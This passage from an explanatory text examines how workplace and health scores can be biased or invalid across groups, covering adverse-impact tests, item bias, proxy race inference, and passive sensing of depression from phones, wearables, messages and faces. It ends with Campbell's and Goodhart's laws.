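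The result depends heavily on the cut-off. If the same employer used the same scores to promote everyone above 63, it would promote 9.7% of A and 3.6% of B. The ratio would be 0.37, a clear failure, although the measurement error is still five points.

Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that the rule is only a rule of thumb that agencies adopted in 1978 to help decide which practices to examine. It also ignores sample size. They compare two firms, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with 10, that each hire 30% of the men and 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.67. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have pointed to discrimination against men. Even at the larger firm, a simple significance test gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the gap could fairly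 easily be due to chance.

Under the federal text, smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they are based on small numbers. In the layoff example, a firm with 500 people in each group would dismiss about 48 from A and 106 from B. A gap that size would almost never arise by chance, so the firm should investigate it despite the ratio of 0.87.

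Neither the ratio nor a significance test shows why the groups differ. Both would give the same results if the records were accurate and B really did perform five points worse. (The rule itself may not survive much longer. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw decades-old federal hiring guidelines, apparently the ones that contain it, has gone to the White House for review.)

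### A group whose scores are noisier

Now suppose the system's errors average zero in both groups. True performance has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in both. Random error has a standard deviation of 5 in A and 10 in B, perhaps because the system has fewer weeks of data for people in B. If the error is independent of true performance, their variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2 in A and √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 in B.

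A cut-off of 30 then selects 3.7% of A and 7.9% of B for layoff. B's rate is again more than double A's, although the groups have the same average score and performance. The ratio of the retention rates is 0.96, which passes the four-fifths rule.

The workers the employer dismisses from B are also better than those it dismisses from A, with an average true level of about 37 compared with about 30. A score of exactly 30 also means something different in each group. The best estimate of the person's true level is 34 in A and 40 in B, because more of a low score in B is likely to be bad luck.

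Some invariance tests would miss this. *Whose Polarization Is It?* flags a measure only if two otherwise equivalent groups have significantly different scores, with a standardised gap of more than 0.3. That rule would catch the first example, where the gap is half a standard deviation, but miss the second, where the gap is zero. An employer should compare the spread of the errors as well as their average.

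It could also reduce the noise. If errors in different weeks are independent, four times as many weeks of data would halve B's error and bring it down to A's level.

### Checking the parts of a score

Many scores add up several items, such as the questions in a staff survey or the lines of a supervisor's checklist. An item shows *differential item functioning* if people from different groups tend to get different results on it even when they have the same level of the construct. Wallin and Huang (2026), in their methods review *Differential Item Functioning*, distinguish this from *impact*, which is a real difference between groups in the construct. For example, members of a stronger team will earn more ticks on a checklist even if every item is fair.

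Suppose supervisors rate each employee on 20 yes-or-no items, and the employer suspects that "speaks up in meetings" disadvantages people working in a second language. The employer can sort employees into bands by their total on the other 19 items and compare the two groups within each band. If 80% of native speakers and 67% of second-language speakers in one band get a yes on this item, their odds are 4 to 1 and about 2 to 1 respectively, an odds ratio of about 2. The Mantel–Haenszel test combines the odds ratios from all the bands and checks whether the result differs from 1 by more than chance would explain.

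That test works best when the disadvantage is about the same at every level. Logistic regression can also detect one that varies:

log-odds of a tick = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

S is the total on the other items, and G is 0 for native speakers and 1 for non-native speakers. If β₃ is zero and β₂ is not, the item gives non-native speakers the same advantage or disadvantage at every value of S, which is called uniform differential item functioning. If β₃ is not zero, the size of the effect changes with S, so the item might be fair to weak employees but unfair to strong ones.

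Both methods match people on S, which is only a proxy. If S leaves out part of the job, people with the same S may differ on the missing part, and a fair item can look unfair. More elaborate methods replace S with a statistical estimate of the construct, but they still calculate that estimate from the items.

All of these methods need some items that are known to be fair, called *anchors*. Wallin and Huang show why with five items. At the same true level, the first three work identically for both groups, while the fourth and fifth give group B an advantage of 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds:

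0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8

If an analyst wrongly chooses the fifth item as the anchor, its difference becomes zero by definition and everything else shifts to match:

−0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0

The three fair items now seem biased against B, and B's estimated average on the construct rises by 0.8. Both versions fit the data equally well, so collecting more data of this kind cannot show which is right.

Some methods assume that most items are fair and set the median difference to zero. That gives the right answer here, because three of the five differences are zero. But if the true differences were 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, they would take 0.6 as the zero point and flag the only fair item as unfair.

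Comparing the parts of a score can reveal that one part is out of line with the rest, but not that all of them share an error. This is a serious limitation for activity scores. Suppose a firm adds up emails, chat messages, logins and edited documents. If a group does much of its work face to face, all four counts will be too low. The counts may still be perfectly consistent with one another, and the analysis will then wrongly indicate that the group works less.

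A single-number score has no other parts to compare it with. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) develops a method for single survey questions that allows the spread of the errors to differ between groups. Even so, one number per person is not enough to separate a shared error from a real difference between groups without outside information.

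When an item fails, its effect on the total score depends on the other items. Small advantages on several items can add up, or they can cancel if they favour different groups. A failure doesn't prove that the item is unfair, since speaking up in meetings, for example, may be part of the job. An employer that wants to compare groups can keep the items that failed and allow for their differences. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) simulated this for a set of political attitude questions, four fair and four not. A model that assumed all the questions worked identically did adequately when the answers contained little noise, but got worse as the noise increased.

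### A model with several proxies for health

In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020), Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues applied these ideas to the health-cost data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They could not reproduce the commercial algorithm's scores exactly, so they built a model that ranked patients similarly (rank correlation 0.82).

They first tried an ordinary fairness correction. They included race when estimating the model, then calculated every patient's score as if the patient were Black, so that two patients who differed only in race got the same score. This only slightly reduced the racial gap in chronic conditions among patients with the same score, and Black patients still had to be sicker than White patients to qualify.

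Boeschoten and colleagues conclude that replacing one proxy with another does not produce parity, because a score that is fair when judged by chronic conditions may be unfair when judged by another aspect of health. Their experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, because it shows that correcting a cost score for race leaves a gap in chronic conditions but did not include a new model trained on chronic conditions alone.

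Their alternative was a *latent-variable model*, which treats health as an unobserved cause of several proxies at once. They used eight: total cost, avoidable cost, the number of active chronic conditions, blood pressure, cholesterol, and measures of diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. In simplified form, each proxy Y is

Y = λH + δG + e

where H is health, G is race, and δ is the difference between Black and White patients with equal health. The patient's earlier records predict H, which then serves as the risk score. Even with every δ set to zero, this model left a much smaller racial gap in chronic conditions than the corrected cost score did.

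The model assumes that health is a common cause of all eight proxies and that the relationships are linear. It also assumes that the remaining errors follow a normal distribution, which is why the researchers used the logarithm of skewed quantities such as cost. Finally, it assumes that the proxies are independent of one another among people with the same health.

The assumption of independence is the most doubtful, because poor access to care lowers both a patient's bills and the number of diagnoses, so the model may overestimate the patient's health. Blood test results help because they do not depend on how often a patient visits, but the patient must visit at least once to be tested.

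When the researchers allowed δ to differ from zero for cost, the model fitted the data significantly better. White patients cost an estimated 21.9% more than equally healthy Black patients (95% confidence interval 18.7% to 25.2%). For avoidable cost the difference was only about 5%, which supports the earlier argument for using it instead of total cost. A note to the paper's table of results contradicts the main text by implying that Black patients cost more. The main text is probably right, since it agrees with what Obermeyer and colleagues found.

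The estimated size of δ for cost also depends on the other proxies, which serve as anchors, so if they are biased, the estimate is too. When the researchers repeated the procedure for the other seven proxies, every one differed reliably between Black and White patients, although some of the differences were tiny, so none was a perfectly unbiased anchor. The model did not need to include these differences to make the risk scores fairer. That is reassuring, but fairness was judged using the same proxies.

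### Measuring the error with a reference sample

To find out how large the error is in each group, an organisation needs a reference measure for a sample of people from each. An employer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose people at random within each group, for example 100 from A and 100 from B.
2. Ask trained assessors to judge their work without seeing the scores or, where possible, knowing who did the work.
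3. Put the assessments on the same scale as the scores and subtract each person's assessment from their score.
4. Compare the average and the spread of these differences between the groups.
5. Report the gap in average error with a confidence interval.

Suppose the scores are too low by an average of 1 point in group A and 6 points in group B, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The estimated gap is 5 points, with a standard error of √(10²/100 + 10²/100) = 1.4, so the 95% interval runs from about 2.2 to 7.8 points.

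In the first layoff example, B's layoff rate would be 14% at the low end of that range (under-recording by 2.2 points) and 30% at the high end (7.8 points), compared with 9.7% for A. The employer can therefore be fairly sure that the score is unfair to B, but not how unfair it is. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side of the estimate would require a sample of about 190 people from each group.

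The spread of the differences includes the assessors' own inconsistency. If two assessors judge some of the same work, the employer can estimate how much this adds and subtract it. The employer should also check whether the error changes with the level of performance, because a system might record routine work accurately but miss the most skilled work.

The measure used to check a score can also be biased. If assessors underrate the same people whose work the system misses, the score will agree with their assessments and appear fair. It is safer for assessors to judge anonymous samples of finished work than to rely on general impressions, though samples can't cover work that leaves nothing to examine.

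Some methods search the existing records for signs of error instead of using a reference sample. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested such methods on medical and other images. They could often identify which group had the faulty labels, but they became less sensitive when the model had learned the systematic errors. The paper therefore recommends treating the results as indicators of possible bias rather than estimates of its size.

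Where no reference measure is possible, an organisation can still do a sensitivity analysis, as Fogliato and colleagues did for COMPAS. Critics had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. One common reply is that this gap results only from different re-arrest rates and would disappear if the two groups reoffended equally often.

To test this reply, the researchers supposed that an extra 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, enough to make the groups' reoffending rates equal. Under most assumptions about which white defendants these were, the disparities were larger than in the recorded data. For simplicity, the analysis assumed that the police made no false arrests and missed no Black reoffenders, though the researchers also show how to drop the second assumption. The result undermines the claim that equal reoffending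 would make the disparities vanish, but it can't show how many offences went unrecorded.

An employer can ask the same kind of question. In the first layoff example, under-recording of about 4.4 points is enough to double B's layoff rate. If the employer can't rule out an error of that size, it can't claim that the score treats the groups equally.

### Small groups

These methods need more people than many employers have in the groups that concern them most. Suppose a firm can assess 100 non-disabled employees but has only 12 who have told it about a disability. With the same spread of errors as before, an estimated shortfall of 5 points has a 95% interval that runs from a shortfall of 11 points to an advantage of 1. The group is too small for a result of "no significant difference" to show that the score is fair to disabled staff.

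The average error may also be the wrong thing to estimate. If six of the 12 lose ten points because they dictate their work and the other six gain ten because they navigate by keyboard, the average error is zero even though all 12 scores are wrong. People who have not disclosed a disability are in the comparison group, which makes a difference between the groups even harder to detect. With so few people, it is better to study each case. The firm can ask each employee how they work, watch what the software records, and correct that person's score.

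Statisticians often handle small groups by *partial pooling*, which moves an uncertain estimate towards what the rest of the data predicts. Suppose the scores of ten people are too low by 8 points on average, and experience suggests that group errors usually vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2. With individual errors as before, partial pooling would reduce the estimated error to about 2.3 points. For a group of 100, the estimate would fall only to 6.4. Partial pooling avoids many false alarms, but it can also hide a real problem in the smallest groups, so a firm should report the original figure too.

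Combining characteristics makes groups even smaller. In an example from Wallin and Huang, a test item shows little difference by sex or by language but works differently for multilingual girls. An analyst can test combinations chosen in advance or use a decision tree to find the characteristics that best separate people for whom the item works differently. *FairTree* (2026) applies this approach to auditing machine-learning models. Searching many possible groups will turn up some differences by chance, so the analyst should confirm any result on new data.

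### When nobody has recorded who belongs to which group

Many organisations have no record of people's race or disability, and American lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race except for mortgages. The most common method of inferring race from names and addresses starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, then adjusts for where the person lives.

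Suppose 60% of people with a surname are Black and 40% are White. In an area whose share of the country's Black population is three times its share of the White population, the odds that a person with that surname is Black are 0.6 × 3 to 0.4 × 1, or an 82% chance. If that ratio is reversed, the chance is 33%. Auditors often give each person the most likely label, so two Black people with the same surname can get different labels because of their addresses. The method also assumes that surnames and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each racial group, which is false when relatives live near one another.

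*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* used 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race to test a version of the method that also uses first names. Of the people this version labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, which the paper reports as its accuracy for Black voters. But of the 433,825 voters who described themselves as Black, it labelled 65% as Black and 32% as White.

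When labelling mistakes are unrelated to the scores, the shrinkage described earlier is easy to calculate. Suppose a system under-records group B by 5 points but not group A, a quarter of the people labelled B belong to A, and a tenth of those labelled A belong to B. The audit will find an average error of −3.75 points among people labelled B and −0.5 among those labelled A, a gap of 3.25 points instead of 5.

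However, mistakes in inferring race are often related to the outcome. The researchers matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Random mislabelling would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but using inferred race increased it to $3.42. This is probably because both the labels and the premiums depend on the neighbourhood. Black voters in mostly White areas, where premiums tend to be lower, are more likely to be labelled White, so the voters labelled Black come disproportionately from areas with higher premiums. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the measured gap shrank slightly.

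An auditor who has only inferred data on race therefore can't assume that the true disparity is larger or smaller than the measured one. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) derives a limit on the error, which grows with both the true disparity and the rate of wrong labels, so audits may be least accurate where disparities are largest. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) instead uses each person's probability of belonging to a group to calculate upper and lower bounds on the disparity. These bounds hold only if the probabilities, the predictions and true group membership are related in certain ways. Auditors also can't use names and addresses to find out whether a score is unfair to disabled people.

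Asking people for their demographic details is usually better. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, lists self-reporting first among the methods, along with linking to other datasets and interviewing the people affected. It also recommends safeguards such as giving the data to a separate team, replacing names with codes and deleting the data after the audit. An outside body that staff trust could hold the answers and return only group results, which might persuade more people to reply. People who reply may still differ from those who don't, so the audit should report the response rate.

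In the United States, employers may soon have less reason to keep such records. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports that the Trump administration wants to drop a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of private employers to submit annual workforce demographic reports. Firms could still ask their own staff, but a firm that stopped collecting the information would find it harder to check whether its scores mean the same thing for different groups.

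## Inferring wellbeing from phones, messages and faces

Some employers and health services want to know how people feel as well as how they perform. Doctors and researchers usually use a short questionnaire to ask people how they feel. Newer systems estimate people's feelings from their phones, wristbands, messages or faces, and most are trained on answers to these questionnaires.

### Questionnaires and interviews

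The WHO-5, a World Health Organization scale, has five statements about the past two weeks, such as having felt cheerful or woken up rested. People rate how often each was true from 0 to 5, and multiplying the total by four gives a score out of 100. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression, including low mood, loss of interest, and problems with sleep and appetite, each rated from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Clinicians commonly treat a total of 10 or more as a reason to assess someone further. Two shorter versions are the PHQ-8, which leaves out the question about self-harm, and the PHQ-2, which keeps only the questions about mood and interest.

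The WHO-5 measures wellbeing, while the PHQ-9 measures symptoms of depression. A person who sleeps and eats normally but takes little pleasure in life may score low on both, which indicates poor wellbeing on the WHO-5 but few symptoms on the PHQ-9. An employer that uses the PHQ-9 to measure "wellbeing" is treating wellbeing as the absence of illness.

Both scales depend on what people remember and are willing to disclose. An employee who suspects that the personnel department will read the answers has reason to tick "not at all". A clinical interview allows follow-up questions but takes a trained person's time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression*, add that clinicians' ratings vary with their expertise and how they interpret a symptom's severity.

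The cut-off of 10 also creates an artificial boundary. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* that symptom scores lie on a continuum, so people who score 9 and 10 hardly differ. But they also cite evidence that the PHQ-8 has measurement invariance across demographic and economic groups. Few activity scores have such evidence to support them.

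### How passive sensing works

*Passive sensing* means inferring a person's state from data that devices collect without asking the person anything. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning*, a 2025 review of 42 studies, describes the method as objective, continuous and non-invasive, unlike occasional questionnaires.

The study by Adler and colleagues shows the usual steps. An app recorded each participant's location every five minutes and the time of every screen unlock. Software then turned these data into *features*, summaries such as hours spent at home, the number of places visited, or the average number of unlocks between 6 a.m. and noon. Finally, a model learned to predict from two weeks of features whether the person's PHQ-8 score was 10 or higher.

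Some features are themselves estimates. The phones in this study did not detect sleep, so the software estimated it from the times when people unlocked their screens. Unlocks are therefore a proxy for sleep, which helps to predict a questionnaire score, which is a proxy for depression.

Researchers can test only part of that chain. Suppose a model's score has a correlation of 0.4 with a questionnaire, and the questionnaire has a correlation of 0.8 with true wellbeing. The correlation between the model's score and true wellbeing could then be anything from about −0.23 to 0.87. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, it is 0.5, so the model is more accurate than the 0.4 suggests. But if the model has learned to recognise people who are open about their feelings, its score may have little to do with how they feel.

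### Studies of people at work

One of the largest workplace studies is the Tesserae project, funded by an American intelligence research agency. *Jointly Predicting Job Performance, Personality, Cognitive Ability, Affect, and Well-Being* (Robles-Granda, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes its 757 participants, office workers from a range of American organisations. Each wore a fitness wristband, installed a phone app, and received four Bluetooth beacons that showed when they were at home or at their desks. Those with Facebook accounts also had to share their posts. The researchers calculated 927 features from these data and used them to predict 19 questionnaire results, including anxiety and positive and negative feelings.

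An outside team then tested the predictions on participants whose data the researchers had not seen. It used Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings agree. If there are no ties, the chance that a model puts two randomly chosen people in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. For positive feelings τ was 0.16, so the model would order about 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. For anxiety τ was 0.14, and for negative feelings it was 0.01, which is no better than chance. The model did best on physical activity and alcohol consumption. For each of these τ was 0.37, so it would order about 68% of pairs correctly.

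The paper also reports that the model's percentage errors were about half those of a baseline that guessed the average. This is hard to reconcile with the outside test, because the errors fell by roughly half for nearly all of the 19 results, including tobacco use, for which τ was slightly negative. One possible explanation is a mix-up between two common versions of this error measure, which differ by a factor of exactly two.

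Other workplace studies have had similar results. *A Survey of Passive Sensing in the Workplace* (Nepal, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) describes one that used heart rate and step counts to sort nurses into a more anxious and a less anxious half, with about 58% accuracy. Another study classified hospital staff's mental wellness with 58% accuracy, using wristbands, sensor-equipped shirts and the staff's movements between rooms. A third sorted construction workers into three levels of stress with 73% accuracy. It checked the results against a stress hormone in saliva instead of a questionnaire, but had only ten participants.

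The survey is still optimistic, and suggests that sensors could help employers understand wellbeing and performance "objectively". Seven of its eleven authors also worked on the Tesserae paper. Most of the models were trained on workers' own reports, which the survey describes as subjective, though the sensors themselves may well be objective.

### When a signal reverses between groups

Early studies of phone sensing and depression often used small groups of similar people, and many produced good results. Adler and colleagues investigated why accuracy fell in larger and more varied samples. They used data from 650 people across the United States. Questionnaire results indicated clinically significant depression in 46% of them. The best model had an AUC of 0.55, meaning that it ranked a depressed person above a healthier one 55% of the time.

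Suppose an employer used a model this accurate on 1,000 staff, of whom 100 are depressed, and set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of the healthy people. If scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the model would flag 90 healthy people and about 14 depressed ones. Picking the same number of staff at random would find about 10 depressed people.

The researchers then checked how each signal related to depression within different groups, and several of the relationships reversed. The numbers below are changes in the log-odds of depression when the signal rises by one standard deviation.

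| Signal | Linked to less depression among | Linked to more depression among |
|---|---|---|
| Morning phone use | People aged 18 to 25 (−0.77) | People aged 65 to 74 (+0.60) |
| Regular daily movement | Employed people (−0.16) | People on disability benefits (+0.44) |
| Variety of places visited | Family income of $60,000–99,999 (−0.34) | Family income under $20,000 (+0.35) |
| Time spent on the move | People with health insurance (−0.15) | People without it (+0.32) |

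In the earlier equation X = λT + b + e, this is a difference in λ, and it is more serious than in the earlier examples because λ changes sign, so adding five points to everyone in the disadvantaged group would not help. A model that doesn't know a person's group has to apply one relationship to everybody, and this model generally treated movement as healthy. Adler and colleagues suggest that people with little money may travel for stressful reasons, such as sorting out benefit payments. The study took place during the pandemic, so low-paid workers may also have been travelling to jobs that exposed them to infection.

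The model therefore made some groups look ill and others look well, whatever their actual condition. It correctly ranked healthy unemployed people below depressed people from other groups only 38% of the time, and depressed employed people above healthy people from other groups only 43% of the time, both worse than the 50% expected by chance.

Some groups were small (only 22 people were aged 65 to 74), so the individual figures are uncertain, and all participants used Android phones. It is also unclear how to fix the problem. The researchers suggest separate models for specific populations, but they cite earlier work in which adding demographic information did not improve predictions. Training a model on each person's own history raised the AUC to 0.68, but assuming that each person's first questionnaire result would never change gave an AUC above 0.80.

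### What people write

People with depression tend to use "I" and "me" more often. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a 2021 review, describes the link as fairly weak but well replicated, and cites an analysis that found it equally across age groups, in both sexes, and in speech and writing. Counting pronouns in workplace messages might therefore seem a safe, if rough, way to detect depression.

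Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether the link between language and depression holds for both Black and White Americans. They recruited 868 Facebook users, half Black and half White, matched for age and sex, who shared their posts and completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. White participants with more severe depression used "I" more, but among Black participants, use of "I" did not vary with depression severity. Five topics involving negative feelings, such as worthlessness and not belonging, showed the same pattern.

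The researchers also trained models to predict depression from the posts. When a model was trained on White participants' language, its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the questionnaire scores of other White participants, and 0.13 with those of Black participants. Training on Black participants' language, the usual remedy, did not improve predictions for Black participants. The correlation was again 0.13, compared with 0.20 for White participants. The absence of Black people from the training data therefore could not fully explain the poor predictions for them.

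Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they didn't examine, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that the setting may matter more. Facebook posts are public, and people who face prejudice have extra reason to keep distress out of them. Private messages or conversations with a therapist might reveal more distress, and newer language models, which learn from far more text, might detect it. These are reasonable objections to a general claim about Black people's language, but they give employers little reason to infer depression from staff messages, because people who are careful on Facebook are likely to be at least as careful in messages their company can read.

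How well pronoun use indicates depression also depends on the language. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link between "I" and the severity of depression in Korean patients, perhaps because Korean speakers often leave pronouns out. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* also found that "I" contributed little, and notes that depressed users of the Chinese platform Weibo often omit the subject of a sentence.

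### What faces show

Emotion-recognition software takes video of a face, measures movements such as a lowered brow or raised lip corners, and labels the expression "angry" or "happy". The European Union largely prohibits its use on workers, but it is legal in many other places. The software relies on the idea that each emotion has its own facial expression.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether emotions can be inferred from facial expressions in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But how people express an emotion varies a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and a scowl often means something other than anger, such as concentration.

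A signal that predicts a feeling better than chance can still be a poor basis for judging one person. Suppose someone is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments at work and scowls in 30% of them, or 15 moments. If the same person also scowls in 4% of the other 950 moments, while reading a spreadsheet or facing a bright window, that adds 38 scowls without anger. Software that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would be wrong in 38 of its 53 reports, or 72%.

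### How accurate the newest systems are

Published accuracy figures vary widely, partly because the studies test different kinds of people. Liu and colleagues combined 16 studies of wristbands and other wearable devices. In the pooled results, models correctly identified 89% of depressed people and 93% of healthy ones. However, at least ten of the studies reused the same recordings of 55 people, so the review provides much less evidence than 16 independent studies would.

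Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues (2026), in *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples*, tested smartwatch data from 282 people, some of them patients at a German clinic and the others Dutch students. The watch data gave an AUC of 0.82. But a model that used only whether someone came from the clinic or the student sample reached 0.78, and controlling for age reduced the watch model's AUC to 0.71. Combining the watch data with the sample gave 0.85, so the watch data did improve the prediction. An employer's staff are not divided into patients and students, and most will fall somewhere in between.

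Models also tend to perform worse on new people. *PULSE* (2026) reports that GLOBEM, a project that tested 18 algorithms on four sets of student data, got many near-chance results when models trained on one set were used to detect depression in another. Following the same person over time is difficult too. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, a 2025 review, found only nine suitable studies of diagnosed patients, only one of which distinguished between different states of the illness. In *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, a year-long study published in 2026, sensor data improved on a simple personal baseline for only some participants.

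Language models have made this inference easier because they don't need a large set of past cases to learn from. In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether students' depression scores had improved, stayed the same or worsened over at least 50 days. Four copies of the model each examined one kind of data: sleep, physical activity, movement between places, or phone use. A fifth combined their reports, and a sixth used the combined report to predict the student's answers to the PHQ-2.

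On 124 students from the GLOBEM data, the system was right about depression 56% of the time. Always answering "stable" would have been right 45% of the time, and the best conventionally trained model reached 47%. For anxiety, the system was right 45% of the time, against 42% for always answering "stable", a difference of about four students. In a second group of 40 students, it scored 52% for depression and 48% for anxiety. GPT-5.4, when given the GLOBEM data and asked directly for an answer on depression, did no better than always answering "stable".

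These are real gains for a system with no training examples, and stronger models may improve on them. But the system also needs an earlier questionnaire from each person, and it is wrong almost half the time. It writes an explanation for every answer, which could help someone notice a mistake. However, Ji and colleagues did not test whether the explanations were accurate.

A larger dataset does not necessarily show whom a model works for. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* (2026) used about 7.5 million screenshots from only 70 people, nearly 85% of them White. That sample was far too small to test for differences between groups. Many other samples are also narrow. In *Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction* (2025), the average age was under 23 and 78% of participants were female. *Digital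 phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (2026) included only students with iPhones.

### Why the same signal can mean different things

In the instructions for their model for judging anxiety, Ji and colleagues wrote that more screen time, especially at night, is associated with higher anxiety. That may be true on average, but a nurse on night shifts uses a phone at three in the morning because that is the middle of the working day, and someone caring for a parent with dementia may be awake then because the parent is. A system that estimates sleep from screen unlocks will record both as sleeping badly. It may be right about the carer, but it cannot distinguish an exhausted carer from a nurse who slept soundly until the afternoon.

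Comparing people with their own past helps with some of these errors. If b is the same on both occasions, subtracting one score from the other cancels it out, so a nurse who always works nights would look stable. But if the hospital moves a nurse from days to nights between the two measurements, sleep, movement and phone use all change, and the system may report a decline in mental health. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that reduced movement could reflect an injury or a new schedule, which only the person can explain.

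Short messages are just as ambiguous. Someone writing in a second language may send "Report not finished. Tomorrow." where a native speaker would add a greeting, an apology and a joke. Software that scores tone may classify the shorter message as low mood or hostility. Message length is an unreliable sign of mood even among native speakers. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, a 2025 review of reviews, reports that depressed people tend to write less on social media, but also cites a review linking depression to longer text messages.

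Some autistic people show little facial expression, or use expressions that others misread, while feeling perfectly content. If software treats a still face as a sign of boredom or sadness, their scores will be too low in every meeting. Comparing each person with their own baseline would remove much of this constant error, but the software could still miss distress that hardly changes their expression. The sensor itself may also be less accurate for some people. Hehlmann and colleagues note that skin tone may affect the accuracy of the optical heart-rate sensors in watches.

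Context could resolve many of these cases. An employer knows who works nights, but it usually doesn't know who is autistic or caring for a parent. A wellbeing tool that took those circumstances into account would have to collect more sensitive information than the questionnaire it was supposed to replace.

### What workers and managers think

People tire of surveys, forget how they felt two weeks ago, and may not seek help until they are seriously ill. The case for these tools is that sensors require no effort from people and might detect a change sooner. Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?*, asked 33 people what they would expect from such a tool at work. Eleven were in leadership, personnel, legal or policy roles, eleven built AI systems, and eleven were workers whom the tools might monitor.

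Several people saw advantages. One worker had taken on so many projects that they kept working while ill with typhoid, and thought a tool might have stopped them earlier. Another, from a culture where telling a manager about such problems is shameful, liked the idea of using an app to raise the subject. Managers could use records of overtime to argue for more staff. A privacy specialist suggested combining everyone's data, without names, to find problems across the organisation.

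That last use is probably the most defensible if staff are told about it in advance, because random errors average out and the organisation can compare each department with its own past. Neither helps if a signal means opposite things for different people in the department, as in Adler and colleagues' data. Combined data can also mislead in other ways. One participant, an AI ethics director, feared that a company would notice a dip in some women's activity during their periods and conclude that women cared less about their jobs.

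The objections mostly concerned what an employer would do with the information. Participants expected companies to use it to get more work out of people, or to offer an app instead of dealing with the causes of stress. They also pointed out that a manager has to both look after staff and judge them. One worker worried that a well-meaning manager would see long hours and withhold a project the worker badly wanted. Others objected to software that contradicted their view of themselves. One builder said that being told they were struggling when they knew they were doing well would feel like being "gaslit". Many wanted the tool to ask them how they felt, or to put them in touch with a person.

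Four of the study's seven authors worked at Microsoft, which sells software for analysing how people work. The paper gives so much space to objections that it hardly reads as marketing. Its sample is a larger limitation, because all the participants were office workers and 29 of the 33 worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees. They were also reacting to illustrated stories about imaginary tools, and every story ended happily.

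The 15 American workers whom Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed for *Emotion AI at Work* (2023) were more hostile. They saw software that infers emotions as a deep violation of privacy, and some expected to have to act out the right emotions to keep their real ones to themselves.

For an employer that mainly wants to reduce survey fatigue, surveying fewer people at a time is simpler than asking staff to wear a device. A firm with 500 staff could send a short questionnaire to 100 of them, chosen at random, each month, so each person would be asked about once every five months. If everyone replied and 30% reported frequent stress, the figure for the whole firm would be accurate to within about 8 percentage points.

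## What happens when people know how they are scored

The tests described so far check a score against how people behave when the test is run. People may behave differently once they learn what their employer counts and what depends on it. Suppose a support desk finds that staff who send more replies also resolve more cases, so it starts paying a bonus for replies. Staff can now earn more by splitting one answer into three messages, and the number of replies may become a much worse guide to their work than it was before the bonus.

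### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The psychologist Donald Campbell, who co-developed the method for testing discriminant validity, argued in the 1970s that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was judging police departments by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, apparently including some he had not committed. This made the figures wrong and distorted sentencing.

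In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a footnote, partly as a joke, that when a government relies on a known statistical pattern to control something, "that regularity will collapse". He was writing about central banks, which were trying to steer the economy using the relationship between the amount of money in circulation, incomes and interest rates. In the early 1970s that relationship broke down in most developed countries, nearly always worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had adopted.

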